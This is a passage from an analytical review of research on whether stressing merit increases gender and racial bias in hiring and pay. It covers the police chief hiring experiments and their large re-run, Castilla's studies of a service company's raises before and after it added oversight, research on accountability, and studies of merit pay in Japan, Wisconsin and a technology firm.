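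Neither experiment shows how well the technique works for managers in firms. Tierney and colleagues' large repeat of the police chief study did not include the commitment condition, so the hiring result still depends on the small original experiment. Committing to criteria early stops evaluators from tailoring them to Brian, but if evaluators decide in advance that a police chief must above all be tough, and they associate toughness with men, the criteria will favour Brian anyway.

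### The large re-run

Tierney and colleagues, who included Uhlmann, put his findings to a much harder test. They combined the police chief scenario from 2005 with the objectivity questions and word puzzle from the third experiment of 2007. A survey firm recruited 3,251 adults in the United States. Their average age was 45, and 71 per cent were women.

Each participant did one of the two word puzzles and then one of four short tasks: answering the objectivity questions, answering the neutral questions, writing about a time they had lived up to a value that mattered to them, or writing about a time they had failed to. The researchers reasoned that if people discriminate to protect their self-image, a reminder of failure should make them discriminate more. Everyone then judged one applicant, either Karen or Brian, who was either streetwise or educated.

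Before collecting the data, the researchers published the predictions of four theories. According to Uhlmann and Cohen's original theory, motivated discrimination, evaluators construct reasons to prefer men. Under cognitive assimilation, stereotypes distort how evaluators see the applicant. Under motivated liberalism, egalitarian convictions now lead people to favour women. Under study savviness, participants guess the purpose of the experiment and favour the woman to avoid looking sexist.

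| | Applicant favoured | What shifts to fit the choice | Effect of feeling objective | Effect of recalling a failure, compared with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated discrimination | Man | Criteria | More bias against women | More bias against women |
| Cognitive assimilation | Man | View of the applicant | None | None |
| Motivated liberalism | Woman | Criteria | More favour for women | More favour for women |
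| Study savviness | Woman | Criteria and view of the applicant | None | None |
| Result | Woman, slightly, among men; no consistent preference among women | Neither, overall | Men rated the woman higher | Men rated the woman lower |

None of the original effects replicated. Male evaluators rated Karen 0.13 standard deviations above Brian (p = .052), while female evaluators rated Brian 0.02 above Karen, a negligible difference. The men's preference for Karen is uncertain, but the 95 per cent confidence interval, based on 921 men, runs from 0.26 in her favour to almost exactly zero. This rules out the preference for men that the original studies found among male evaluators.

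The researchers also planned a second analysis that left out careless or suspicious participants. In it, men preferred Karen by about 0.15 (p = .096) and women preferred Brian by about 0.10 (p = .047). The full sample is a safer guide. The second analysis is hard to interpret because one exclusion rule removed people who said the applicant's gender had influenced their ratings, and some of them may have been showing the bias the researchers were looking for. The rules also excluded 45 per cent of the men but only 28 per cent of the women.

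Few researchers expected this result. The team showed 194 of them the study design and asked for forecasts, and 184 predicted that male evaluators would favour the man. The average forecast was a preference of 0.36 standard deviations.

### What the reversal means for the theory

Men who had answered the objectivity questions rated Karen more favourably. Participants who considered their judgements highly objective also tended to adjust the criteria in her favour, the opposite of the 2005 result. If a merit statement makes managers feel objective, on this evidence it should help women, at least when the managers are men.

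The reversal could still be consistent with the idea that feeling objective makes people trust their beliefs. A man who thinks Karen would be the better chief, or that police departments have overlooked women like her, should also act on that belief when he feels objective. Tierney and colleagues included this possibility in their plan as a prediction of motivated liberalism. Participants who rejected sexist statements did tend to favour the woman.

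A theory that can explain bias in either direction needs to predict which direction a given person's bias will take. The re-run is only a limited test of this, because participants answered the questions about sexism after judging the applicant. Someone who had just given Karen a high rating may have rejected the sexist statements to stay consistent. The word puzzle was a better test, since it came before the rating and the researchers controlled it. If feeling objective makes people trust whatever is on their minds, people who had just read about Barbie and make-up should have been harder on Karen after the objectivity questions. Only female evaluators showed anything like the original pattern of stereotype-based discrimination, and that result depended on how the researchers analysed the data. The puzzle may have been too weak to bring a stereotype to mind, but that would also be a problem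 for the original experiment.

Testing the effect of the questions on men also needs a larger sample. The study was large, but only half of the participants did one of the two question tasks. That leaves about 460 men for the comparison that bears most directly on self-perceived objectivity. A comparison of that size meets the usual standard of an 80 per cent chance of detection only if the preference for one applicant changes by at least about half a standard deviation.

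A simpler explanation for the reversal is that asking evaluators whether they consider all the facts may remind them to do so. Those who take the reminder seriously might look for signs of bias and then overcorrect, as people sometimes do after a warning. A merit statement could also act as a reminder, which is one reason to test actual merit statements rather than rely on questions about objectivity.

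Tierney and colleagues think study savviness is the best overall explanation, followed by motivated liberalism. People who had taken part in a similar study before were more favourable to the woman, and earlier research has found that men are more likely than women to say they fear looking sexist. That fear would explain why men favoured Karen more than women did, even though men support feminism less on average. But the answers were anonymous, so these men would have had to care how they looked to themselves or to a stranger who could not identify them.

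If the explanation is right, the result may not apply much to managers who are filling a real vacancy and have no reason to think that anyone is studying them. The researchers planned further tests with students and other adults in laboratories, partly because online participants had seen so many experiments. The re-run also took place more than 15 years after the original studies, and the #MeToo movement had made mistreatment of women a prominent public issue in between. These data can't be used to distinguish a change in attitudes from a false original result.

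One result did match the original theory's prediction. Men who wrote about failing to live up to a value were less favourable to Karen than men who wrote about succeeding. They no longer preferred Karen, but they did not prefer Brian either. The researchers suggest that a fear of looking sexist was competing with a need to protect a damaged self-image, but they call this explanation highly speculative.

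### A licence to act and confidence in a belief

Moral credentials and self-perceived objectivity both predict that a merit statement will increase bias in the situation Castilla and Benard studied, so the bonus results can't show which is the cause. The two explanations differ in what holds the manager back before the statement. In the credentials explanation, the manager worries that choosing the man would be sexist. If objectivity is the cause, the manager believes one candidate is better but has some doubt, which the statement reduces.

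The two accounts therefore make different predictions for some kinds of evaluator. The table shows how a merit statement should change these evaluators' decisions if only one mechanism operates.

| The evaluator's view before reading the statement | If it gives a credential | If it raises confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The man is probably better, but choosing him might be sexist | Favours the man more | Favours the man more |
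| The man is probably better, and there is nothing wrong with saying so | No change | Favours the man more |
| The woman is probably better | Little or no change | Favours the woman more |
| Sex tells us nothing about who is better | No change | No change |

Evaluators without a stereotype provide a check on both explanations, because if a merit statement makes even them favour men, something else is causing the effect. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need evaluators who expect the woman to do better. A credential that shows they are not prejudiced against women should have little effect on their choices, because nobody needs that excuse to hire a woman. Greater confidence in their own judgement should make them favour her more.

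In one experiment in Uhlmann and Cohen's 2005 paper, participants hiring a professor of women's studies shifted their criteria to suit the woman. That job would suit a test in which evaluators fill both it and the police chief's post. Researchers could first measure, in a separate session, which sex the evaluators expect to do better in each job. Half the evaluators would then read a merit statement and half a neutral text. Confidence would be the likelier cause if the statement increased the preference for men in the police job and for women in the university job, and credentials would be if it affected only the police job.

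The result could still be ambiguous, because some evaluators may worry about being unfair to men, and a merit statement could make them feel free to prefer a woman. Effron and his co-authors found a hint of a similar effect with race, when endorsing Obama seemed to make people low in prejudice feel free to give more money to the Black group.

Beliefs that have nothing to do with prejudice avoid this difficulty. Suppose some evaluators think that people who have worked at large companies make better consultants. Acting on that belief would not look sexist or racist, so they need no moral credential. But if a merit statement makes people trust their own judgement, it should increase the advantage they give both to men and to applicants from large companies. Adding previous employers to the reviews at ServiceOne would be enough to test this.

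The same experiment could include the two questions that Tierney and his colleagues asked after the hiring decision, about whether the participant's judgements had been logical and objective. Participants' answers would show whether a merit statement changes how objective managers feel. Even a perfect replication of Uhlmann and Cohen's results would not test this link without these questions.

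## A service company's pay records before and after it added oversight

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from people who judged invented employees. Castilla also had the personnel files of a real company, which he calls ServiCo and later used as the model for ServiceOne. According to Government Executive's *The False Promise of Meritocracy* (2015), these files gave him the idea for the experiments. He had found unequal raises even though the company said it paid for performance, and he wondered whether the pursuit of merit was itself triggering bias.

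ServiCo is a private American service company with more than 20,000 workers. In *Gender, Race, and Meritocracy in Organizational Careers*, Castilla followed 8,898 of its support staff, including clerks, technicians and administrators, from 1996 to 2003. About two-thirds were women, and the average salary in 2003 was about $41,000. The company did not let him see pay data for managers, executives or senior professionals, so the results apply only to staff below that level.

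The company introduced its performance system in 1994, after consultants reported that staff were unhappy with their supervisors and got too little feedback. Each year a supervisor scores every employee from 1 to 5 and discusses the score with them. Someone more senior, usually the head of the unit, then recommends a raise or a small bonus, and the human resources department approves it. According to the evaluation form, "performance is the primary basis for all salary increases". This is close to a merit statement, although "primary" allows for other reasons.

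### Equal scores and unequal raises

Castilla was looking for a performance-reward gap, a difference in raises between groups with the same scores. In simplified form, his model predicts each salary from the salary a year earlier:

ln(salary this year) = b × ln(salary last year) + score + group + controls

The controls include job title, unit, supervisor, education, age and time at the company. The group term shows how far, for example, women's salaries fall behind men's in one year when everything else in the model is equal. Salaries enter the model as logarithms, so a group term of −0.004 means women's salaries fall behind by about 0.4 per cent.

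That estimate was for women. Black and Hispanic employees fell behind white employees in pay by 0.5 per cent a year, and employees born abroad fell behind those born in the United States by 0.6 per cent. Asian American employees did not fall behind.

The 0.4 per cent that women lost is about $165 a year on the average salary. This is small compared with the salary, but it is two-fifths of what an employee gained by scoring 4 instead of 3. In the same model, a score of 4 was worth 1.0 per cent more than a score of 3, and a score of 5 was worth 1.8 per cent more.

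Castilla's illustration makes the gap look smaller than his model implies. In it, a man and a woman both start on $20,000, and each year he gets a 10 per cent raise and she gets 9.96 per cent. After ten years she earns about $200 a year less. But Castilla takes the 0.4 per cent off the raise here, while in his model it comes off the whole salary. The woman's salary should therefore rise to about $21,912 in the first year, not $21,992. After ten years, the gap would be between about 2 and 4 per cent, or roughly $900 to $1,900 a year, depending on the version of his model. Few of the staff would have had a gap this large, since in 2003 they had been at ServiCo for an average of less than three years.

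Castilla also looked for gaps at other points in people's careers. The table shows the differences he found after applying the controls, except for the scores, where he compared the overall distribution without them.

| Outcome | Women | Black and Hispanic staff | Staff born abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance scores | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Starting salary | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | 4.5% lower |
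| Chance of getting a raise or bonus | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | 14.5% lower |
| Yearly salary growth with equal scores | 0.4% lower | 0.5% lower | 0.6% lower |
| Promotion | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

Castilla thinks the gap appears in the size of raises because colleagues can't see it there. He and Benard later made the same argument about bonuses. For women, the result on who got a raise is solid because it draws on 9,191 raises and bonuses. The promotion result is much weaker because there were only 262 promotions. Women's estimated promotion rate was 20 per cent below men's, with a 95 per cent interval from 40 per cent below to 7 per cent above. Castilla acknowledges that 262 promotions may have been too few to reveal a gap.

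Employees born abroad did not fit the pattern. They were less likely to get any raise, which colleagues could notice, and they started on lower salaries. Visibility may reduce some kinds of bias more than others, or these employees may have differed from their colleagues in ways not recorded in the files, such as how well they knew English.

Castilla also tested whether a high score raised pay less for some groups. For Black employees, the extra reward for scoring 5 rather than 3 was 2.0 percentage points smaller, which was enough to cancel that reward. This estimate is statistically significant on its own, but the differences by race are not jointly significant (p = .078). Women seem to have lost about the same amount whatever their score.

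### What the first set of records leaves open

Castilla writes in his abstract that merit policies with little transparency or accountability "can actually increase ascriptive bias", meaning bias based on traits such as sex and race. His data can't show an increase, because they begin two years after ServiCo adopted its merit system and include only people who worked under it.

One hint about how pay worked before comes from a 1993 survey, in which an employee complained that "we all get the same salary increase every year!" If that was true, unit heads had little chance to give women smaller raises until the new system let them set the amounts. That discretion could have created the gap, whether or not anyone told them that the company was fair. But this was one employee's impression, and equal raises would have preserved any inequality already in salaries.

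Employees with the same score may also have performed differently. In 2003, 72 per cent of evaluation scores were a 4 or a 5, so each score covered a wide range of performance. Castilla told Workforce, a management magazine, in November 2008 that a unit head could decide that an employee with a 5 was a "high five" and deserved more. Some of the gap could reflect differences in performance that unit heads knew about and the scores left out, but it would reflect bias if unit heads were more willing to see a man as a high five.

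Castilla rejects the idea that white men had earned their larger raises. He cites experiments in which women and minorities had to perform better than white men before people judged them equally able. If supervisors at ServiCo applied the same double standard, a woman rated 4 was probably doing better work than a man rated 4, which would make the true gap larger than 0.4 per cent. This is plausible, but those experiments did not involve ServiCo's supervisors. His models also omit children, periods of leave, outside job offers and requests for a raise, any of which could affect pay.

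The electronic files did not identify who recommended each raise. When Castilla compares employees with the same supervisor, he means the person who scored them, who usually did not set their pay. He used interviews to work out where the gap arose. Human resources staff told him that they did not reject recommendations or change the amounts, and he told Workforce that they "basically rubber-stamped" the recommendations. This suggests that the gap arose in the unit heads' decisions. Nobody measured how objective or unprejudiced the unit heads felt, so we can't use the records to test whether moral credentials or self-perceived objectivity explain the gap.

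### The changes of 2004

Castilla's *Accounting for the Gap* (2015) studies the same company again. Its figures for 1996 to 2003 come from the same 8,898 employees, so they are not independent evidence of the gap. It also covers 2005 to 2009, after ServiCo had changed how it set raises.

In the summer of 2004, Castilla presented his results to nine senior people at ServiCo, including the chief executive. He told Workforce that the executives were shocked and immediately asked him what to do. The new procedures began that November. A performance-reward committee monitored pay decisions across the company, and unit heads had to justify on a form the amount they gave each employee. The committee could also change the unit heads' decisions, according to a summary of *Achieving Meritocracy in the Workplace*, Castilla's 2016 article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review.

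These measures made unit heads accountable, since they had to explain their decisions to people who could overrule them. The company also made pay more transparent, mainly to its managers. Each year the committee reported the average and range of awards for each performance score. Executives could see these figures for every division, and unit heads could compare their unit with others in the same division. Before this, a unit head who gave a woman slightly less than a man with the same score had no easy way to see that other units were doing the same. Castilla cites an experiment in which people noticed less discrimination when they received the information piece by piece than when they received it all at once.

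The table shows how far each group's salaries fell behind each year, as a percentage of salary, among employees with the same scores. It compares women with men, Black and Hispanic staff with white staff, and staff born abroad with those born in the United States. The last two columns cover only employees whose managers were at ServiCo both before and after the change.

| Group | All staff, before | All staff, after | Same managers, before | Same managers, after |
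|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Black staff | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Hispanic staff | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Staff born abroad | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Among all staff, the gaps fell by half or more, and none of the remaining gaps was statistically significant. The changes in the gaps between the two periods were jointly significant (p < .001). Women's gap also fell from 0.4 to 0.2 per cent among the 3,193 employees who were at ServiCo throughout, so staff turnover can't easily explain the result.

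The last two columns, which Castilla used to check that the improvement did not come from replacing managers, are less encouraging. The gaps hardly shrank, and two of them grew. Castilla considers the results similar to the main ones, since the gaps are again no longer significant, but they lost significance because the estimates became much less precise. For women, the margin of error rose from about 0.3 percentage points before the change to more than one point afterwards, so the gap could have disappeared, stayed the same or doubled.

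This group includes 4,987 of the 5,719 employees analysed after the change, so it should closely resemble the whole staff. Its estimates imply that much of the improvement came from employees with new managers, but they are so imprecise that they may well be wrong. The evidence therefore suggests that the gap at ServiCo narrowed after 2004, but it is weaker than the summary of Castilla's 2016 article implies by calling the remaining differences "negligible".

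### What else changed at the same time

Castilla attributes the improvement to accountability and transparency. But in the Workforce interview he says the company also began "assigning an exact increase for each rating". A unit that brought in more revenue could give larger raises, but it had to apply the same formula to everyone.

A fixed amount for each score would remove the performance-reward gap. If every employee in a unit who scores 5 gets 4 per cent, women and men with that score get the same, even if the unit head is biased and nobody checks. But unit heads must have kept some discretion, or they would have had nothing to justify on the form. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the formula and how much from having to explain the remaining choices.

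It is also unclear whether the gap narrowed because unit heads recommended fairer raises or because the committee, which could change awards, corrected unfair ones. Comparing the raises unit heads first recommended with what the company paid would show which happened. A firm that wants to copy ServiCo needs to know whether a form is enough or whether someone has to review every award.

The executives had also just learned that their company paid women and minorities less for the same scores. Such a finding can change behaviour without any new procedure, especially when the chief executive takes an interest. According to the summary of the 2016 article, executives and managers said in later interviews that both accountability and transparency had helped. They had seen the changes first-hand, but they could not know what would have happened without them, and they had reason to favour a system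 they had adopted.

The study did not compare ServiCo with a similar company that had not made the changes. ServiCo had 12 divisions, so it could have introduced the committee in six, chosen at random, and in the other six a year later. A smaller gap in the first six than in the other six during that year would have been good evidence that the new procedures worked. Introducing the formula separately would have shown what it contributed.

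The link between scores and pay became stronger after 2004. Among employees who stayed throughout, those rated 5 earned 2.5 per cent more than those rated 3 before the change and 4.3 per cent more afterwards. Unit heads were now supposed to base raises entirely on performance, an instruction closer than the old wording to the merit statement in the bonus experiments. If stressing merit always increased bias, the pay gap between demographic groups should have widened, but it did not. The new oversight may have offset any harm from stressing merit, or stressing merit may have done no harm at this company.

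Before the company added oversight, employees rated 2 (needs improvement) received smaller raises than those rated 3. Afterwards they received larger raises than those rated 3, by about 2 per cent of salary, which is hard to explain in a company that pays for performance. Some units may have been raising very low salaries, but something other than performance was clearly still affecting pay.

### When having to explain a decision helps

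Castilla bases his case for accountability on psychological experiments as well as ServiCo's pay records. He told MIT News that managers think more carefully when they know others will review their decisions. People do so in some conditions, but in others they tell reviewers what they want to hear or defend what they have already decided.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) produced all three responses in one experiment, reported in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*. They asked 325 people for their views on four disputed policies, including the death penalty and affirmative action quotas. Some participants answered anonymously. Others expected to justify their views in a recorded conversation with someone they knew was liberal, someone they knew was conservative, or someone whose views they did not know. Half of each group wrote down their thoughts before stating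 their position, and the other half afterwards.

People who knew their listener's views shifted their own views closer to the listener's. Those who did not know, and who wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, considered more sides of each question and tried to reconcile them. The researchers call this pre-emptive self-criticism, because people look for objections a critic might raise and deal with them in advance. People who had already stated a position spent more of their effort defending it, especially if they expected to have to justify it.

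A 2017 interview in Government Executive uses "elastic-band shifts" to describe how people move towards their audience's views and snap back once the audience has gone. A manager who gives fair raises only to please a committee may stop when the committee disbands. The interview calls it more perverse when people defend a decision they can no longer change, because doing so makes them more extreme and more rigid.

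*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the research and sets out when careful thought is most likely. Before forming an opinion, people should learn that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy, and judge how people reached the decision as well as what they decided. People who have to defend their process have a reason to check each step instead of looking for the quickest way to a required result.

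Even careful thought does not always improve a decision. Lerner and Tetlock note that accountable people sometimes give more weight to irrelevant information to show that they have considered everything. If participants in the bonus experiments had been required to justify each bonus, they might have searched the written comments for a difference and paid Michael and Patricia less equally.

Most of these experiments took place in laboratories, and managers at work may have stronger reasons to please people. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability did not always lead them to stress the most accurate information, and it could make them favour information acceptable to the people they answered to. According to a National Academies chapter on intelligence analysts, the effect of accountability depends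 on details such as whether analysts know their reviewers' views and whether the reviewers tolerate dissent.

ServiCo's procedures met some of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. Unit heads knew before they set raises that they would have to explain them to the committee, which was well informed and had an obvious reason to ask. The committee looked at both the process and the results. But the company had created it after finding that women and minorities received smaller raises, so any unit head who knew this could guess that it wanted equal pay for equal scores. The research suggests that those unit heads would be at least as likely to conform to the committee's views as to think carefully.

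Conformity may be enough for a company that wants to pay people fairly, but it is less useful if managers move the bias somewhere the committee does not look. A unit head could no longer give a woman who scored 5 a smaller raise than a man with the same score, but a supervisor could score her 4 instead. Castilla checked for this and found that the scores of men and women, and of the other groups, remained similarly distributed after 2004. In 2008, he had raised the possibility that supervisors already gave balanced scores because others could check them, while unit heads quietly discounted the scores of women and minorities.

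The order in which unit heads completed the form could also matter. Someone who chooses an amount and then writes the reason is in much the same position as participants who had already stated their view, and may just defend the number. In Lindner and colleagues' experiment on age discrimination, fairness norms changed the reasons people gave but not the applicants they chose. Asking for the reasons before the manager settles on an amount would be an easy improvement.

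Research on moral licensing suggests one way oversight could backfire. Rotella and colleagues found the strongest licensing effects when someone was watching, so a unit head who has just assured the committee that pay should follow merit might feel freer to favour a man. The gaps among all staff at ServiCo narrowed instead. If licensing occurred there, the form, the formula and the committee's power to change awards together outweighed it.

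ServiCo never varied its merit policy and its oversight separately, so we can't tell from its records whether accountability removes a bias that a merit statement creates. An experiment could test this with four groups. Half the people would read the merit statement and half a neutral text, and within each half, some would expect to explain their bonuses to a reviewer whose views they did not know. If accountability removes the bias, the statement should increase the gap between Michael's and Patricia's bonuses only among people who expect no review. Researchers would need about 400 people in each group, or 1,600 in all, to detect the complete removal of an effect as small as the one in Castilla and Benard's study 3.

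## Firms that moved to merit-based rewards

Castilla had no records from before ServiCo adopted merit pay, so Japan is a better place to study the effect of switching to it. Large Japanese firms traditionally raised pay with length of service, but many began to reward performance instead after the economy stalled in the early 1990s. Kim's *Wage System Reform in Japan* reports that by 2012 about 60 per cent of firms with at least 1,000 employees used performance to help set base salaries.

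### Bonuses at 400 Japanese companies

Mun and Kodama (2021), in *Meritocracy at Work?*, followed 400,000 employees of 400 large Japanese companies over 12 years. The gap between men's and women's bonuses was larger in workplaces with merit-based reward systems than in those without, but the gap in total annual pay was not reliably larger. After workplaces switched to merit-based rewards, the pay gap widened among young workers and narrowed among managers.

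A wider gap in bonuses can be hard to detect in total pay. Suppose a man earns ¥5 million a year, ¥1 million of it as a bonus, and a woman's bonus falls a further 5 per cent behind his. She loses ¥50,000, or 1 per cent of his total pay. Kodama, in *Path to Correcting Gender Inequality*, estimates that women in Japan earn 33 per cent less a year than men of similar age and education in the same workplace. Researchers could miss a one-point change in a gap that large. The result for total pay is therefore consistent with the result for bonuses, but it suggests that merit pay added little to existing inequality.

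Mun put the findings more strongly in the University of Illinois press release for the study, *Merit-based employment practices contribute to gender pay gap, study says*. She said that "in most cases, rewards were distributed in a more, not less, biased way" at workplaces that adopted merit systems. The results for total pay and for managers do not fit that description. She also said that the reforms seem to have preserved a very large pay gap, which fits those results better.

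Pay records alone cannot show that the bonuses were biased. A wage census records what people earned but not how supervisors scored their work, so it can't reveal a performance-reward gap. Women's bonuses could also have fallen behind because women received lower scores or produced less.

The pay rules themselves could explain the contrast between young workers and managers. Under seniority pay, a man and a woman who join in the same year earn much the same at first, so a switch to merit pay has little gap to narrow. Seniority pay later penalises women who have taken time out, and merit pay can reduce that penalty. If talk of merit simply made evaluators more biased, the gap should have widened among managers too, unless executives take more care over managers' pay or the few women who become managers are exceptionally good.

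### More women at the bottom and fewer at the top

Todorova, an accounting researcher at Bocconi University in Milan, describes a pattern in promotions in *The Paradox of Meritocracy* that differs from Castilla and Benard's paradox of the same name. Her article presents *Does a High-Performance Culture Fix the Leaky Pipeline?*, a working paper she wrote with colleagues. They combined an international survey of firms' management practices with information from employees' online profiles. The practices included ranking staff, tying pay and promotion to measured results, and removing or reassigning weak performers.

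Firms that relied more on these practices had more women in junior posts and fewer in top management. Hiring more junior women would by itself steepen the drop in women's share between junior and top posts. If women hold 20 per cent of top posts in two firms but 40 per cent of junior posts in one and 50 per cent in the other, their share falls by 20 points in the first and 30 in the second. But this can't explain why the performance-driven firms also had fewer women at the top. Todorova and her co-authors found that, in these firms, women were less likely to be promoted or hired from outside into senior roles, and that departures were not the main reason for their lower numbers at the top.

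These associations between a firm's practices and its staff don't show what would happen if the same firm changed its practices. Kato and Kodama (2015), in *Work-Life Balance Practices, Performance-Related Pay, and Gender Equality in the Workplace*, came closer to showing this by comparing each listed Japanese company with itself over time, from 2003 to 2011. After a company introduced performance pay, it had about 0.4 fewer women at the level of department head, where the average was 1.2. The estimate is less secure than the size of the database suggests, because the analysis required data on how long each company had used performance pay, and at most 659 of the more than 5,000 yearly company records included this.

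The loss was concentrated in companies with informal procedures. Some companies used management by objectives, in which a supervisor and an employee agree on goals and later check whether the employee has met them. Kato and Kodama found no loss of women department heads in these companies, but a loss of about one per company in the rest. The results differed similarly by whether management and staff shared information openly. In companies where they did not, performance pay was associated with 0.6 fewer women department heads, 5 fewer women managers and 45 fewer women in the regular workforce.

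### Which employers choose merit pay

Employers do not adopt merit pay at random. Many Japanese firms adopted it during a long period of economic stagnation, when they also had other reasons to reorganise. Comparing the same company before and after adoption controls for lasting differences between companies, such as a traditional culture, but not for other changes made at the same time.

The fall in women department heads looks suspicious because it was immediate. People usually need many years to reach that level, so a pay system that held women back should reduce their number slowly, as fewer won promotion. Kato and Kodama's model separates immediate from gradual change, and the loss of 0.4 is the immediate change. A reorganisation that removed some departments could produce a sudden loss more easily than biased performance reviews could.

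The US state of Wisconsin offers stronger evidence because chance largely determined when each school district could change its pay system. Teachers' pay had followed fixed schedules based on seniority and qualifications. A 2011 law known as Act 10 stopped unions from negotiating those schedules. The law was intended to help close a $3.6 billion budget shortfall, according to Education Next's *Wisconsin's Act 10, Flexible Pay, and the Impact on Teacher Labor Markets* (2023).

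Districts gained their new freedom over pay at different times, as their existing union agreements expired. Biasi and Sarsons (2022), in *Flexible Wages, Bargaining, and the Gender Gap*, used these dates to measure the effect of flexible pay. Women's salaries fell relative to those of men with the same credentials, and the gap was larger among younger teachers. Ravitch (2021), in *Study Weakening Unions Increases Gender Gap in Wages*, relays the finding that five years after the agreements expired, men earned about 1 per cent more than women with similar experience and skills.

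The Wisconsin result makes it harder to attribute every such gap to the kind of employer that abandons seniority pay. But it also shows that a gap can open for reasons unrelated to the paradox of meritocracy. The districts could now bargain with individual teachers, and Biasi and Sarsons report survey evidence that women were less likely to negotiate, especially with a man. If men ask for more pay more often, a school head who gives more to whoever asks will pay men more, even if that head doesn't feel objective and has heard nothing about merit.

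### Long hours counted as merit

Todorova suggests that performance-driven firms reward constant availability and uninterrupted careers, which become harder for women to sustain once they have children. Kodama notes that when two people are equally skilled, the one who works longer produces more. If a man works 50 hours a week and a woman who is equally productive per hour works 40, he produces 25 per cent more. A manager who pays strictly for total output will give him a larger bonus, even while judging their output by the same standard.

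Two studies of Japanese workplaces support parts of this explanation. *Management Practices Meet Labor Market Outcomes* found that employees became more likely to work more than moderate overtime at establishments that introduced more structured bonuses and promotions. *Unpacking the Child Penalty Using Personnel Data* (Okuyama, Murooka and Yamaguchi, 2026) used one firm's records to study how having children affects earnings. It found that shorter hours first reduced pay tied directly to time worked. They also led to lower evaluations, which later reduced promotions.

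Long hours explain the pattern in Todorova's study well, where women do well early in their careers and fall behind later. They explain the Japanese bonus study less well, because the gap there widened among young workers, many of whom would not have had children yet. They also don't easily explain why management by objectives prevented the loss of women department heads. If women had lost ground only because they worked fewer hours, clear goals should not have helped them much, unless the goals replaced hours as the measure of performance.

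Whether this counts as bias depends on what the employer means by merit. An employer that wants as much work as possible from each person may regard the larger bonus as fair. But if supervisors treat long hours as a sign of commitment and ignore what people produce, they will underrate an efficient employee who goes home at five.

### More room for judgement

Paying for performance instead of length of service gives managers more chances to act on a preference they already had. Mun says the effect on bonuses is larger because bonuses depend more directly on individual performance than base pay does. Bonuses would therefore also depend more on managers' judgement, and Kato and Kodama's results for companies with clear goals are consistent with this. But Kato and Kodama recorded only once whether each company used management by objectives, so the companies that used it may have treated women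 better for other reasons.

Limiting managers' freedom does not always help women. Grabner, Klein and Sedatole (2026), in *Contemporary Performance Management Practices and the Gender Pay Gap*, compared the pay of more than 23,000 professional employees in 150 organisations. The pay gap between men and women of the same rank was larger in organisations that used forced distribution, which requires managers to place fixed shares of their staff in each rating category. A manager with only one high rating left cannot give it to two good employees. The choice between them may then depend on small differences or stereotypes, as it could have when Castilla and Benard's participants divided a fixed sum.

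Kodama adds that performance depends heavily on the tasks people receive. If a supervisor gives a man the most important client and a woman the routine accounts, then rewards both strictly by results, the man will earn more. Neither a merit statement nor a fair bonus formula would correct this, because the unfairness comes before anyone measures performance.

### Who joins and who leaves

A pay system can also change who works at a firm. If merit pay attracts young women, the average woman at the firm will be younger and earn less, even if the firm treats every woman as it did before. Researchers can adjust for age and length of service, but not for everything that distinguishes people who choose a firm with merit pay.

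Kato and Kodama (2017) reviewed research on "high-performance" management practices in *Women in the Workplace and Management Practices*. Like Todorova, they found that firms using these practices had more women but little sign of a smaller pay gap. They suggest that women may avoid performance pay because it increases competition, citing experiments in which women were less willing than men to compete. But Todorova found more women in junior posts at performance-driven firms, which counts against this as an explanation of who joins. She thinks these firms look fair to ambitious women at the start of their careers. If she is right, the firms should have more strong female candidates for promotion, which makes it harder to attribute women's lower promotion rate to a lack of ambition.

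Departures matter less in the best studies. Todorova found that departures were not the main cause of the shortage of senior women. In Wisconsin, the gap did not come from men moving more readily to better-paid jobs.

### Formal reviews that narrowed the gap

The strongest evidence that a change to pay reviews can help women comes from a randomised experiment at a multinational technology firm. *Closing the Gender Gap in Salary Increases* (Alfitian, Deversi and Sliwka, 2023) studied 623 middle managers who set raises for 8,951 employees in January 2020. The firm gave managers a budget and encouraged them to consider performance, but let them divide the money as they liked. Under this standard procedure, women's raises were about 12 per cent smaller than those of men in the same job and at the same point in its salary range. If a man got a 3 per cent raise, a comparable woman got about 2.6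 per cent. The gap appeared only in teams led by men.

For the other managers, the researchers changed how the firm calculated the budget. Each employee now added an amount to it that depended on where their salary stood in the range for the job:

amount = k × (1 − p²)

p runs from 0 at the bottom of the salary range to 1 at the top, and k is the same for everyone in the same range and country. An employee a quarter of the way up added 0.94k to their manager's total, and one three-quarters of the way up added 0.44k. The formula ignored sex, but it moved money to managers whose staff earned less than the market rate. Some of these managers saw only the new total. Others also saw a suggested range or an exact suggested raise for each employee, which they could ignore.

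All three versions reduced the gap, and the one with exact suggestions eliminated it. Most of the reduction came from moving money between managers, although the suggestions also tended to make raises more equal within teams. Alfitian and colleagues found no sign that managers rewarded performance less. Managers who saw only the new total were less satisfied with the process than those under the standard procedure, apparently because some had gained nothing from the new budgets.

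This is good evidence that firms can close a gap in raises while leaving managers some discretion. It does not show that merit pay closes the gap, because the formula used people's current salaries rather than their performance. The best evidence that merit pay can do so is the narrower gap among Japanese managers after a switch to merit-based rewards. Grabner and colleagues also found smaller pay gaps in organisations with calibration committees, where managers meet to compare and adjust their ratings. But the organisations chose their own procedures, so those that already cared about equal pay may have been more likely to set up a committee.

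### A field test of the statement

All of these studies are about pay and evaluation practices, and none isolates the effect of what employers said about them. Firms in Japan often changed their practices and their message together. Kim describes firms that reformed their pay under the slogan "transition from seniority to performance", so their managers received a new message about merit along with new power over pay. Either could explain a larger bonus gap afterwards. The technology firm asked its managers to consider performance in every version of the experiment, so the experiment can't measure the effect of that request.

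Alfitian and colleagues' experiment could be adapted to test a merit statement with few changes. The firm's managers entered raises in a software tool, which could show a merit statement to a randomly chosen half of them and a neutral text of the same length to the rest. Budgets, performance scores and review procedures would be the same for both halves. The researchers would estimate how the merit statement affected the difference in raises between men and women with the same score, job and position in the salary range.

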